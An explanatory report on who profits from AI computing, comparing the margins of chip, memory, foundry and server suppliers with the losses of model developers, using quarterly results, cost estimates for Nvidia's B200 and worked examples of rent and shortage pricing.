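# Who profits from AI computing: the margins of hardware and cloud suppliers and the returns of their buyers

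## What does it mean to say that suppliers of AI computing take most of the profit?

AI computing is the processing power that companies use to build artificial-intelligence models and run them for customers. A long chain of firms supplies it, including chip factories, memory makers, server assemblers and cloud companies. Firms at the end of the chain sell chatbots, coding tools and other software to businesses and the public. Since the AI boom began in 2023, investors and economists have argued over which firms in this chain keep the profit. A common answer is that the sellers of chips, memory and computing capacity earn exceptional profits while their customers struggle to earn any.

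In a note from Apollo (2026), Torsten Slok, the investment firm's chief economist, compared average profit margins along the chain and found 41% for makers of chips and memory and −59% for model developers, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. A company with a margin of −59% spends $159 for every $100 of revenue. Slok observes that in most industries the firm that deals with the end customer tends to have the higher margin, whereas in AI margins rise with distance from the end user. Slok concludes that investors, rather than customers, are funding the boom's profits, which makes "the 41% contingent on the -59% continuing to be financeable".

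Investors care because the sums are so large. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that AI capital spending is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than railways or electrification took, and far exceeds the money coming in. Competition officials worry that preferential partnerships with the leaders in chips and cloud services could give a handful of companies a decisive advantage (OECD, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, 2026). If the buyers cannot earn a return, they may also stop building. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*, quotes a June 2026 warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that disappointment could "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust".

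### From the chip factory to the user

A chain of companies produces accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The Dutch company ASML sells chip factories the only machines that can print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, buys those machines along with silicon wafers and chemicals, prints circuits to other companies' designs, and charges those companies for the finished wafers. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which contribute the design and much of the software and leave the leading-edge manufacturing to TSMC.

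An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all of it. A further step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory to the processor. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of that step at 90% and finds that markets generally become more concentrated further back in the supply chain, from AI models towards raw materials.

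Server assemblers such as Foxconn, Dell and Super Micro buy accelerators, ordinary processors and networking parts and turn them into racks ready for a data centre. They are hardware suppliers too, but they rely on sales volume rather than high margins. Huxiu's *AI的钱，被谁赚走了？* (2026) gives a net margin of only about 3.8% for two large Chinese-listed assemblers.

Cloud companies buy the racks, land, buildings and electricity. They run the data centres and sell computing time by the hour or under contracts that last years. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds.

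Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that time for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. They sell subscriptions and metered access, which is priced per token (a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes). Application firms buy the metered access and build it into products for users such as lawyers or customer-service teams. How much a model developer earns from what its model makes possible depends on the contract. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) describes the example of a drug that a company develops with a model's help. The model developer might collect only access fees, or it might also receive milestone payments, royalties or a return on an ownership stake.

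Payments run from users back to toolmakers, but users are not the only source of money. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* also lists venture capital and the part of the hyperscalers' older profits, debt and share issues that they redirect into AI. A good part of the money comes from advertising, online retail and office software, which are highly profitable businesses. This qualifies Slok's account, in which loss-making developers raise the capital that pays for the chips.

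A cloud company buys chips and rents them out, so "buyer" and "seller" are roles in a transaction, and many firms play several. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) maps the 20 largest AI firms across five layers (computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications) and records whether each firm sells in a layer or only builds for its own use. The listed American firms worked in about two layers each in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it avoids Nvidia's margin, and any savings appear, if anywhere, in the profits of another part of Google. A comparison that sorts whole companies into layers will miss those savings.

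### What a margin measures

Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what a firm sold, as a share of revenue. Operating margin also subtracts the cost of research, sales and administration, but not interest or tax. Return on invested capital is yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital tied up in the business, so unlike the two margins, it reflects how much money the owners had to put in.

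Two hypothetical firms have the same revenue. One makes chips and owns expensive factories, while the other buys parts, assembles them into racks and sells the racks a few weeks later.

| | Chip maker | Server assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100m | $100m |
| Direct cost of goods sold | $25m | $90m |
| Gross margin | 75% | 10% |
| Research, sales and administration | $35m | $5m |
| Operating margin | 40% | 5% |
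| Operating profit after 20% tax | $32m | $4m |
| Capital tied up | $160m | $20m |
| Return on invested capital | 20% | 20% |

Return on capital equals the after-tax operating margin multiplied by revenue per dollar of capital. This is 32% × 0.625 for the chip maker and 4% × 5 for the assembler. Both come to 20%, so the chip maker's higher margin does not bring its investors a higher return on capital.

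The UK's competition regulator treated margins and return on capital as separate measures when it studied cloud companies. *Appendix E Profitability analysis* compares the margins of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, but calculates a return on capital only for Amazon and Microsoft. Google's cloud business first reported a profit in 2023, and its return could have exceeded its cost of capital (the return investors require for bearing the risk) for at most 18 months.

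Much of the disagreement about who profits from AI arises because people cite different measures of profit from the same accounts. In May 2026, three months before Slok's note, *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) argued nearly the opposite of what he did. It claimed that model developers had gone from capturing almost none of AI's value to capturing all of it within a year. Its main evidence was an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% within months. Slok's −59% is an operating margin, which also subtracts spending on research and training, so both figures could be right for the same company. For example, a developer that keeps $70 of every $100 it charges for answering requests, and spends $130 on research and on training its next model, has an operating margin of −60%.

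### When is a high margin a rent?

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. A high margin may contain a lot of rent or none, because the supplier may need the money to pay for research, build factories, or get through weak years in a cyclical business.

Suppose an existing memory factory can make one more chip for $10 in materials, power and wages, and sell it for $30. The owner would keep the factory running at any price above $10, so the other $20 is more than is needed to keep it open. If building the factory, including a normal return to investors, cost $15 per chip over its life, then $15 of the $20 is quasi-rent. It repays past investment, and the owner would not have built the factory without expecting to receive it. The remaining $5 exists because buyers want more chips than the existing factories can make. If competitors can open new factories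 within a few years, that $5 is also quasi-rent, because it lasts only until the new supply arrives. It is a lasting economic rent only if something, such as a patent or customers' dependence on one company's software, keeps the new supply out.

These dollars all look alike in a company's accounts, but they call for different responses. A regulator who forced the price down to $10 would save buyers money this year, but probably no new factory would be built as a result. An investor who treats the last $5 as permanent will overpay for the shares, even if the company is excellent. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes this second point about chip makers and traces their rents to several causes: demand in excess of supply, limits on manufacturing, software, and the cost of switching to a rival. These causes fade at different speeds. A shortage ends when factories open, and it can look worse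 than it is because customers worried about supply place duplicate orders. Customers' reliance on familiar software probably lasts longer. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, credit much of Nvidia's dominance to CUDA, the programming platform that comes with its chips and has become the industry standard.

Market share does not settle the question either. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators by Akimitsu's count, but Akimitsu also notes, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, that a market can become concentrated because an efficient firm has won customers. Return on capital can mislead too. Accountants deduct most research spending in the year it occurs, so a chip designer with no factories reports little capital, and its return looks very high even though it may still be recovering what it spent on a decade of earlier research. A successful firm's accounts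 also leave out the money that its failed rivals lost.

### Margin and share of profit

Suppliers take most of the profit if they earn most of the dollars of profit, and high margins alone don't show that they do. A firm that earns 5% on $100 billion of sales makes more money than one that earns 60% on $5 billion. Apollo's averages weight every company equally, so AMD counts as much as Nvidia, which is far larger. The cloud group combines Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud units with the hardware assemblers Dell, Foxconn and Super Micro, so its average doesn't represent either kind of business. The group for models and applications contains only OpenAI and Anthropic, so its average of −59% could mean that one broke even and the other lost $118 for every $100 of revenue.

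Shares of profit are also hard to interpret when some firms lose money, because they can exceed 100%. If chip makers earned $200 billion and developers lost $50 billion, the total profit would be $150 billion and the chip makers' share would be 133%. Comparing dollar amounts at each stage of the supply chain is safer.

Apoorv Agrawal of Altimeter Capital, an investor who has backed OpenAI, told Murawczyk in a 2026 interview for the *Stanford Review* that AI brings in about $300 billion in revenue at the chip layer, $150 billion in infrastructure and $100 billion in applications. *AI Supercycle Economics Part 1*, a second-hand summary of an Agrawal lecture by Fighter's World, also says that chips take most of the profit, but it puts total AI revenue for 2026 at $435 billion, while the interview figures add up to $550 billion. These numbers are rough, and the layers overlap because one layer's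 sales are the next layer's costs.

Part of the imbalance between suppliers and buyers comes from timing. A chip maker records the whole sale on delivery. The cloud company that buys the chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them (depreciation) and collects rental income over the same years. So $300 billion of chips with a five-year life adds $60 billion a year to the buyers' costs. While purchases are growing fast, suppliers' revenue can be much higher than their customers', even if every data centre eventually earns back its cost.

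### Three claims in one

The common view that suppliers of AI computing take most of the profit combines three claims: that suppliers' margins are unusually high, that buyers' returns are poor, and that the high margins cause the poor returns. The third claim can be true only if the first two are, but either of the first two can be true on its own.

On suppliers' margins, the best evidence for the claim would be returns on capital that stay well above the cost of capital in both booms and downturns, even after adjusting for past research spending. If many hardware firms had thin margins, the claim would apply to only a few parts of the supply chain. If suppliers' returns were ordinary when averaged over a full cycle, that would count against the claim as a whole.

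Returns have to be judged differently for each kind of buyer. A cloud company's rental income has to cover depreciation, power and the cost of capital. A developer needs a model to earn back its training cost before a better one replaces it. A year's operating loss is weak evidence that a model has failed to do so, because that year's revenue comes from older models while most of the spending goes into newer ones. Persistent losses on models that have already been replaced would be much stronger evidence. For businesses that use AI, the return is whatever they save or newly earn, minus what they pay for AI, and their accounts may never list it under AI. The venture firm Sequoia's calculation of a gap between AI spending and AI revenue covers the whole chain, so it doesn't show which buyers are losing money.

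The causal claim is the hardest to test because it concerns what buyers would earn if chips were cheaper. That depends largely on the chips' share of the buyer's costs. Akimitsu sets out the standard rule that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If accelerators make up 40% of the cost of an hour's computing, a 10% rise in their price raises the cost of that hour by about 4%.

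The same reasoning gives a rough check on Slok's averages. A developer that spends $159 for every $100 of revenue loses $59. If, for illustration, 60% of the spending goes on computing and half of the computing bill pays for hardware, the hardware costs about $48. Removing the supplier's entire 41% margin would save about $20 and reduce the loss to about $39. Removing the margins of the supplier's own suppliers as well would save more. Economists call this accumulation of margins double marginalisation, and it makes the final product more expensive than it would be from a single integrated firm. On these assumptions, chip prices account for a substantial part of the loss but not most of it, though different assumptions could reverse that conclusion.

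Comparisons between buyers would be better evidence than arithmetic of whether suppliers' prices cause buyers' losses. If high prices are the cause, developers with cheaper access to chips, especially Google, should do much better than similar rivals who rent Nvidia's, and buyers' returns should improve when rental prices fall. Price wars among buyers, or a choice to spend heavily on training, could explain the losses without high chip prices. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Nvidia could charge about 40% more for its Rubin servers and customers would still get cheaper computing than before. This suggests that Nvidia lets its buyers keep some of the savings, which is a further argument against blaming its prices for their losses. But the estimate rests on their own cost models, and a customer spending investors' money may be willing to pay prices that its own sales could never support.

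In Slok's argument, developers' access to capital keeps up the demand for chips, and that demand keeps up suppliers' margins. Investors' willingness to pay for growth would then cause both the suppliers' high margins and the developers' losses. This differs from the popular version, in which suppliers squeeze their customers and cheaper chips should therefore raise the customers' profits. If chip prices instead fall because developers can no longer raise money, suppliers and developers will both be in trouble.

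## How much do the makers of AI hardware earn?

The most profitable makers of AI hardware keep between 59% and roughly 80% of their revenue as operating profit, well above Slok's average of 41% for chips and memory. Nvidia is the best known, but the memory makers now have higher margins and, combined, larger profits. Server assemblers meet the same demand but keep a few cents of each dollar of revenue.

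NVIDIA reports operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. The figures for Samsung's chip division come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and those for SK Hynix come from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). TSMC's revenue and gross margin come from Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026), and its operating margin comes from the company's own results. Micron's figures are for an earlier quarter, which ended in May.

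| | Quarter | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Aug–Oct 2026 | $115.8bn | 74.8% | 67% | $77.5bn |
| Samsung, chip division | Jul–Sep 2026 | $110bn | over 72% | 72% | $80bn |
| SK Hynix | Jul–Sep 2026 | $79bn | over 80% | 80% | $62.8bn |
| TSMC | Jul–Sep 2026 | $46.7bn | 66.4% | 58.7% | $27.4bn |
| Micron, three business units | Mar–May 2026 | $27.7bn | 86% | 83% | $23bn |

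The dollar amounts for the two Korean companies assume about 1,330 won to the dollar. Their gross margins are minimums inferred from their operating margins. The Micron row combines the units that sell to ordinary data centres, phone and PC makers, and car and industrial customers, but excludes the unit that sells to the largest cloud companies.

Unlike revenues, operating profits along the chain can be added up without double counting, because each firm has already deducted what it paid its suppliers. Nvidia, Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and TSMC earned about $248 billion in operating profit in a single quarter. Samsung and SK Hynix earned 58% of that, Nvidia 31% and TSMC 11%. Samsung's small lead over Nvidia means little, because it would vanish at an exchange rate of 1,375 won to the dollar, but the two memory makers' combined lead is far too large to be erased by such a change.

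It is also very new. A year earlier, SK Hynix had an operating profit of 11.4 trillion won (DIGITIMES, *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*) and Samsung's chip division had 7.0 trillion (The Tech Outlook, *Samsung Electronics announces Q3 2025 results*). Together that was about $14 billion at the same exchange rate, when Nvidia was earning $36 billion. The 2025 picture of AI profits, with Nvidia far ahead of everyone else, is now badly out of date.

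These figures are company totals, which include products unrelated to AI. This hardly matters for Nvidia, which gets 93% of its revenue from data centres. TSMC's closest category, high-performance computing, supplies 68% of its revenue but is broader than AI, as Nordqvist points out. The figures also cover different quarters, which matters at least for Micron. Revenue at its ordinary data-centre unit doubled from one quarter to the next, and the company forecast total revenue of about $50 billion for the quarter after that. A comparison for July to September would almost certainly show Micron earning much more.

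### Why SK Hynix's net profit was so much lower

SK hynix (2026) reported a net profit of 39.8 trillion won for the third quarter, less than half its operating profit of 83.3 trillion. Net profit fell 58% from the previous quarter, but that does not by itself show that the memory boom was ending.

The gap comes mostly from exchange-rate losses, a fall in the value of the company's investments and a large tax bill, rather than from the memory business (신, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 순이익 58% 급감···환차손·2분기 투자이익 기저효과*). An exporter that is owed dollars records an accounting loss when the won rises, because those dollars are worth fewer won. If, for illustration, tax took a quarter of pre-tax profit, a net profit of 39.8 trillion won would mean about 53 trillion before tax and about 30 trillion of losses outside the operating business.

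Another reason net profit fell so steeply from the previous quarter is that large one-off investment gains had raised the second-quarter figure to 93.9 trillion won, about 50% more than operating profit. *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) also attributes part of that quarter's unexpectedly high net profit to favourable non-operating items. Net profit had also exceeded operating profit in the third quarter of 2025. Operating profit is the better guide to earnings from AI hardware, and it rose 38% in the quarter in which net profit fell 58%.

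### How far margins have risen

The next table gives operating margins before the boom, a year ago and now. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from the companies' annual accounts, except SK Hynix's, which are for third quarters and come from Lee's *SK Hynix, 3Q Operating Profit 1.2997 Trillion KRW... Up 175% YoY* and Park's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix Q3 Operating Profit Down 60%*. Micron's two older figures cover the whole company, and its two recent ones cover the three units above.

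| | 2019 or 2020 | 2022 | A year ago | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 26% | 16% | 63% | 67% |
| TSMC | 35% | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| SK Hynix | 16% | 15% | 47% | 80% |
| Samsung, chip division | 22% | 24% | 21% | 72% |
| Micron | 32% | 32% | 16% | 83% |

Nvidia's 16% margin comes from a bad year, when sales of graphics cards for games collapsed; its margin was 37% the year before. Even compared with its best year before the boom, its margin has roughly doubled, and most of that rise had happened by late 2025. TSMC was already very profitable before ChatGPT's release, and its margin has risen by nine points since 2022. The memory makers followed a different pattern. Samsung's chip division was no more profitable in the third quarter of 2025 than in 2019, and then its margin more than tripled in twelve months.

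Nvidia's operating margin rose from 26% in the year to January 2020 to about 67% now. Its gross margin rose from 62% to about 75%, while its spending on research, sales and administration fell from 36% of revenue to 8%. That fall accounts for about two-thirds of the 41-point increase, and it comes from scale. Nvidia spends far more on research than it did, but its revenue in a single quarter is now ten times what it was in that whole year. Spreading research spending over more chips raises the margin without raising the price a customer pays per chip.

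The other third is a higher mark-up. At a gross margin of 62%, the price is 2.6 times the direct cost, and at 75% it is four times. If Nvidia still charged 2.6 times the direct cost, its customers would pay about a third less for the same hardware.

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the memory maker SK Hynix's revenue rose by 80 trillion won while its operating costs rose by only about 8 trillion, so 90% of the extra revenue became profit. If it had quadrupled its sales by making four times as many chips, it would have spent much more on silicon, power and machinery. Most of the increase must therefore have come from higher prices for each chip or from selling more expensive kinds. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* cites both causes.

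The memory business has long gone through booms and busts, and memory makers have often defended high profits as compensation for the bad years. In the last bust, SK Hynix began losing money at the end of 2022, and in the third quarter of 2023 it lost 1.79 trillion won, about 20% of its sales, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix cuts losses in Q3 on higher AI memory chip sales* (2023). At its 2026 rate of profit, the company earns that amount in two days and would earn ten times as much in less than three weeks. Making up for 2023 can therefore explain only a tiny part of the present margins.

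Some of the money will pay for new factories. TSMC's capital expenditure was $13.8 billion in the third quarter, half its operating profit. The other leading firms are also returning a lot of cash to shareholders. Nvidia paid out $28.1 billion in the quarter through share purchases and dividends, and SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won for 2026, more than its record quarterly operating profit. Companies that needed their whole margin to pay for expansion would not do this. Still, shareholders need some reward for the money they put in years ago, so we can't tell from the payouts alone how much of the profit is rent.

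### Phone and computer makers pay as well

Micron's huge margins do not seem to come only from AI customers. Micron reported an operating margin of 86% for the unit that sells memory for phones and PCs, slightly higher than the 83% for its ordinary data-centre unit. Even the unit for cars and industrial equipment made 75%. A year earlier the three units' margins were 15%, 20% and 11%.

The likely reason is that the same factories can make several kinds of memory. When AI customers bid for more of the output, less is left for everyone else, and the price of ordinary memory rises too. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, reports the same pattern at Samsung, where server demand led the increase but prices rose for every use. The AI boom may have caused nearly all of the memory makers' extra profit, but some of that profit comes from other customers, such as people who buy laptops.

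Samsung both makes memory and uses it in its own devices. Its division for phones, televisions and appliances lost 800 billion won in the quarter, including 600 billion from phones and network equipment. More expensive memory probably contributed to the loss, although Samsung's results do not break it down by cause. The loss is tiny compared with the chip division's profit, so the group as a whole gains enormously from high memory prices. Phone makers that don't produce memory have no such profit to offset their higher costs.

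The figures for Samsung's chip division don't show memory's margin separately, because they also include its own processors and its foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies. Memory brought in 140.7 trillion of the division's 147.1 trillion won in revenue. Its operating margin would be about 76%, close to SK Hynix's, if the other businesses together broke even, and higher if they made a loss.

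### Selling AI hardware at thin margins

Some server assemblers keep little of the money from the AI boom. In the year to June 2023, Super Micro's gross margin was 18% on sales of $7.1 billion. Two years later, its sales had tripled to $22 billion and its margin had fallen to 11%. In the last quarter of 2025, its sales were $12.7 billion, more than twice those of the same quarter a year before, but its gross margin had fallen from 11.8% to 6.3%. Its gross profit therefore rose by only about a fifth, from roughly $670 million to $800 million.

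Foxconn, the largest assembler, had a gross margin of about 6% and an operating margin of about 3% in 2024. Together with Huxiu's similar figure for two Chinese-listed assemblers, this is fairly good evidence that assembly has not been very profitable. These results are older than those of the chip and memory makers, and the shortages of 2026 could have changed assemblers' margins. An assembler that stocked up on memory before prices rose may have done very well for a few months. But Super Micro's margin fell while its sales were growing fastest, whereas SK Hynix's margin rose as its sales grew.

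Assemblers' margins are lower partly because they count the full price of a server as revenue, including the accelerators they bought from Nvidia. Suppose an assembler sells a server for $100, buys $92 of parts, spends $5 on its own work and keeps $3. Its operating margin is 3%, but it keeps 38% of the $8 it added. Its margin would be much higher if the customer bought the accelerators directly and paid it only for the assembly. A thin margin on revenue means that assemblers keep a small share of what buyers spend on AI, but it doesn't mean that assembly is a bad business.

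Designing accelerators does not guarantee margins as high as Nvidia's. AMD also designs them and relies on the same suppliers, but in 2025 its gross margin was about 50% and its operating margin about 11%. The comparison is rough because AMD also sells many ordinary processors and its accounts include large charges for past acquisitions, but those two factors alone cannot explain a gap of more than 50 points in operating margin. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own chips, had an operating margin of about 40% in its 2025 financial year, though a big software business contributes to that.

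ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines. Its sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News. But its operating margin in 2025 was about 35%, much lower than that of its customer TSMC, so being the only supplier of something essential does not guarantee the highest margin in the supply chain.

### What one accelerator costs to make

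Company accounts don't show how much Nvidia charges above cost for a particular chip, but outside estimates do. The most detailed is *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the development of AI. The B200 is an accelerator from Blackwell, the generation before Nvidia's current Rubin chips.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
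|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | about $2,900 |
| Two processor chips | about $900 |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
| Packaging, circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | about $1,600 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The memory figure is based on a price of about $15 per gigabyte, and the figure for packaging and the remaining parts is the total minus all the other costs. Epoch AI estimated the rest from what outsiders know about Nvidia's suppliers. A wafer at TSMC costs an estimated $17,000. About 64 chips of this size fit on one, and if 60% of them work, each good chip costs roughly $450. Each B200 uses two. TSMC then joins them to the memory, and a failure at that step ruins both the processor chips and the memory. If one package in five fails, Nvidia pays for a quarter more chips and memory than it can sell, which adds about $950.

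Nobody outside the companies knows these numbers exactly, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and ran the calculation many times with different values. The packaging losses are the least certain part and could be from $420 to $1,700. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James had earlier put the cost of a B200 at about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which is reassuring, though both probably draw on some of the same industry reports.

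Nvidia's design makes the product valuable, but TSMC's charge for manufacturing the processor is only about a seventh of the $6,400 production cost. Memory costs three times as much as the processor. These are the prices Nvidia pays, so they include its suppliers' profits. At the operating margins that TSMC and SK Hynix had in late 2025, about $1,800 of the $6,400 would be profit for the makers of the processor chips and the memory.

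At a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, a production cost of $6,400 gives a gross margin of 79% to 84%. The price is less reliable than the cost. It comes from a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who later added that prices would vary because Nvidia would not be selling just the chip. In an older estimate, the same Raymond James analyst put the cost of the H100, the accelerator that Nvidia sold in the first years of the boom, at $3,100. The usual H100 price of $30,000 to $40,000 would imply a margin of 90% or more, but Nvidia's partners charged that price when supply was tightest, and it included their own mark-up. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put Nvidia's margin on the H100 at more than 85%.

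Nvidia's gross margin for the whole company was about 73% when Epoch AI made its estimate, several points below the margin on the chip. Most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, trays and whole racks, which contain many parts on which Nvidia probably earns a much lower margin. If it sold a $32,000 chip at an 80% margin together with $4,000 of other parts at a 20% margin, it would make $26,400 on $36,000 of sales, or 73%. As complete racks make up more of its sales, Nvidia's overall margin can fall even if it charges the same for the accelerators.

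Neither margin includes research costs. Huang has said that Nvidia spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs. Epoch AI assumes that the company will ship 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. If all $10 billion went to Blackwell, research would add a little over $2,000 to the cost of each unit, for a total of about $8,500. At a price of $30,000, the margin would still be 72%. The need to pay for research is a good reason for a margin well above zero, but at Nvidia's volumes it accounts for a small part of the gap between cost and price.

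The estimate also predates most of the rise in memory prices. If high-bandwidth memory doubled in price, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make, including the larger loss on each failed package. At a selling price of $35,000, its gross margin would fall from 82% to 71%. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin, however, was slightly higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, although the company expects it to fall somewhat after that. Nvidia may have bought its memory under contracts that held the price down, or passed the increase on to its customers.

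## Why can some hardware makers charge so far above cost?

Some makers of AI hardware can charge several times their production cost because buyers value the equipment highly and have few other suppliers. Memory makers' margins are high mainly because of a shortage, and were much lower until demand exceeded what their factories could produce. Nvidia benefits from shortages too, but its margin was already high a year ago, before memory became so expensive. That margin is probably due more to the performance of its systems and the difficulty of switching away from its software.

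### How a shortage sets the price

Suppose three memory makers can each make chips for $20 apiece, including the cost of the factory. At a price of $100 nobody buys, and every $1 off the price sells another million chips. If each firm makes the quantity that earns it the most, given what the other two make, each makes 20 million. The 60 million chips sell for $40 each, so half the price is margin.

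Now AI raises demand to P = 200 − Q. New factories take years to build, so the three firms still make 60 million chips. At any price below $140, buyers want more chips than that, so they bid the price up to $140. Everyone pays this price, which is what a chip is worth to the marginal buyer, the last one to get a chip. Each chip still costs $20 to make, so the margin has risen from 50% to 86%.

Once the three firms have built all the factories they want, they make 135 million chips and the price falls to $65. So $45 of the $120 mark-up comes from having only three sellers. The other $75 comes from the shortage and is quasi-rent.

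The real memory business has behaved much like this. The same three companies made all the high-bandwidth memory in 2023, when SK Hynix was losing money, and still do in 2026, when it is earning record profits, so the number of sellers cannot explain the swing. A memory maker with idle machines can gain by undercutting the other two, but one that has sold everything it can make has no reason to cut its price. The small number of sellers mostly affects how long high prices last, because no fourth company can start making advanced memory quickly.

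### When several parts are scarce

An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the part in shortest supply limits how many Nvidia can sell. Suppose TSMC could make processors for 10 million accelerators and package 8 million, but the memory makers could supply enough for only 6 million. Extra packaging capacity would then be worth nothing, while one more set of memory would let Nvidia sell one more accelerator. The memory makers could therefore ask for almost all of the accelerator's price above the cost of its other parts. If they expanded to 9 million sets, packaging would become the limit and TSMC could ask for that surplus instead.

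The main bottleneck seems to have shifted during the boom from TSMC's advanced packaging in 2023 and 2024 to memory by August 2026. In FactSet's transcript *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory". When an analyst asked Jensen Huang to rank the constraints, from electricity to memory to wafers, he declined and said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since announced plans to expand manufacturing with companies such as Amkor, which packages chips, and Ibiden, which makes the small boards beneath them, which suggests that parts other than memory could also hold up production.

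The owner of the scarcest part can count on capturing the surplus only if the other parts come from competing suppliers, none of whom can hold out for more. Nvidia needs the memory makers, and they have no other customer quite like Nvidia, so the two sides have to bargain over the surplus.

A supplier may choose to charge less than it could. TSMC dominates advanced packaging and makes Nvidia's processors, yet Epoch AI estimates that it charges only about $900 for the two processors in a B200 chip. Doubling that price would add about $900 to Nvidia's cost for a chip that sells for at least $30,000. TSMC could almost certainly have charged more during the boom, and much of the money it gave up went to Nvidia. TSMC probably values steady orders from large customers, and higher prices could push those customers to help Samsung or Intel catch up.

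Nvidia also reserves scarce parts years ahead. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* shows that its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory. About 96% of that falls due by January 2029. By the end of October the total was $390 billion, and *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that supply agreements now run to the end of the decade.

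A rival with an equally good design would still have to find memory and packaging that Nvidia had not already reserved. The shortage protects Nvidia from competitors even while it raises Nvidia's costs. But if demand falls, Nvidia could end up paying for reserved parts it can't use.

### Nvidia charges less than the shortage would allow

In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, which begins in February 2027. Nvidia had secured enough supply for growth of about 70%. It could therefore supply about 170 of every 200 units customers wanted, which would leave about 15% of demand unmet, or less if duplicate orders had inflated the forecasts.

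To end the shortage by price alone, Nvidia would have to raise its price until customers wanted only 170. That would take an increase of about 18% if each 1% increase in price reduces demand by about 1%, or about 38% if it reduces demand by only half a percent.

*直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports from the November earnings call that Nvidia charges all customers the same price and rations its output. Nvidia schedules deliveries based on whether a customer's site can take the equipment and whether the money is in place.

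A customer who gets chips this way pays less than the market would bear and keeps the difference. Rental prices give some idea of its size. Customers are renewing long leases on Hopper accelerators, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at up to twice the original rent. Rents for the newer B300 have risen more than 60% since its launch, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the same call. These figures come from Nvidia, which wants investors to believe that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" may describe only a few leases. Still, if rents are rising at all on equipment that cloud companies already own, those companies, rather than Nvidia, are getting some of the gains from the shortage.

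Nvidia may charge less than it could for much the same reasons as TSMC. Its largest customers are the most able to design their own chips, and charging them so much that they gained nothing from buying Nvidia's would encourage them to do it sooner. Kress said in November that Nvidia was confident in its pricing but might adjust it as competition changes.

### Pricing by output

Nvidia talks to investors more about its sales per gigawatt of data-centre power than about the price of a chip. A data centre can draw only as much electricity as its grid connection or generators allow, and large new connections take years to get. Once the power is fixed, the owner's income depends on how much useful output the equipment produces with it.

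High output per watt supports a high price only if nobody else offers it. Suppose a rival's equipment for a one-gigawatt site sells for $25 billion and would bring in $15 billion a year after running costs, while Nvidia's would bring in $20 billion. Over four years Nvidia's equipment would earn $20 billion more, so the buyer should be willing to pay up to $45 billion for it, ignoring interest, whether it cost $5 billion or $15 billion to make. If the rival improved its equipment to bring in $18 billion a year, Nvidia's advantage would shrink to $8 billion and its highest possible price to $33 billion.

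Huang put Nvidia's sales at about $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the newest generation. The cost of a complete one-gigawatt data centre rose from perhaps $30 billion to $60 billion over about five years, so Nvidia's share rose from about 60% to 67%.

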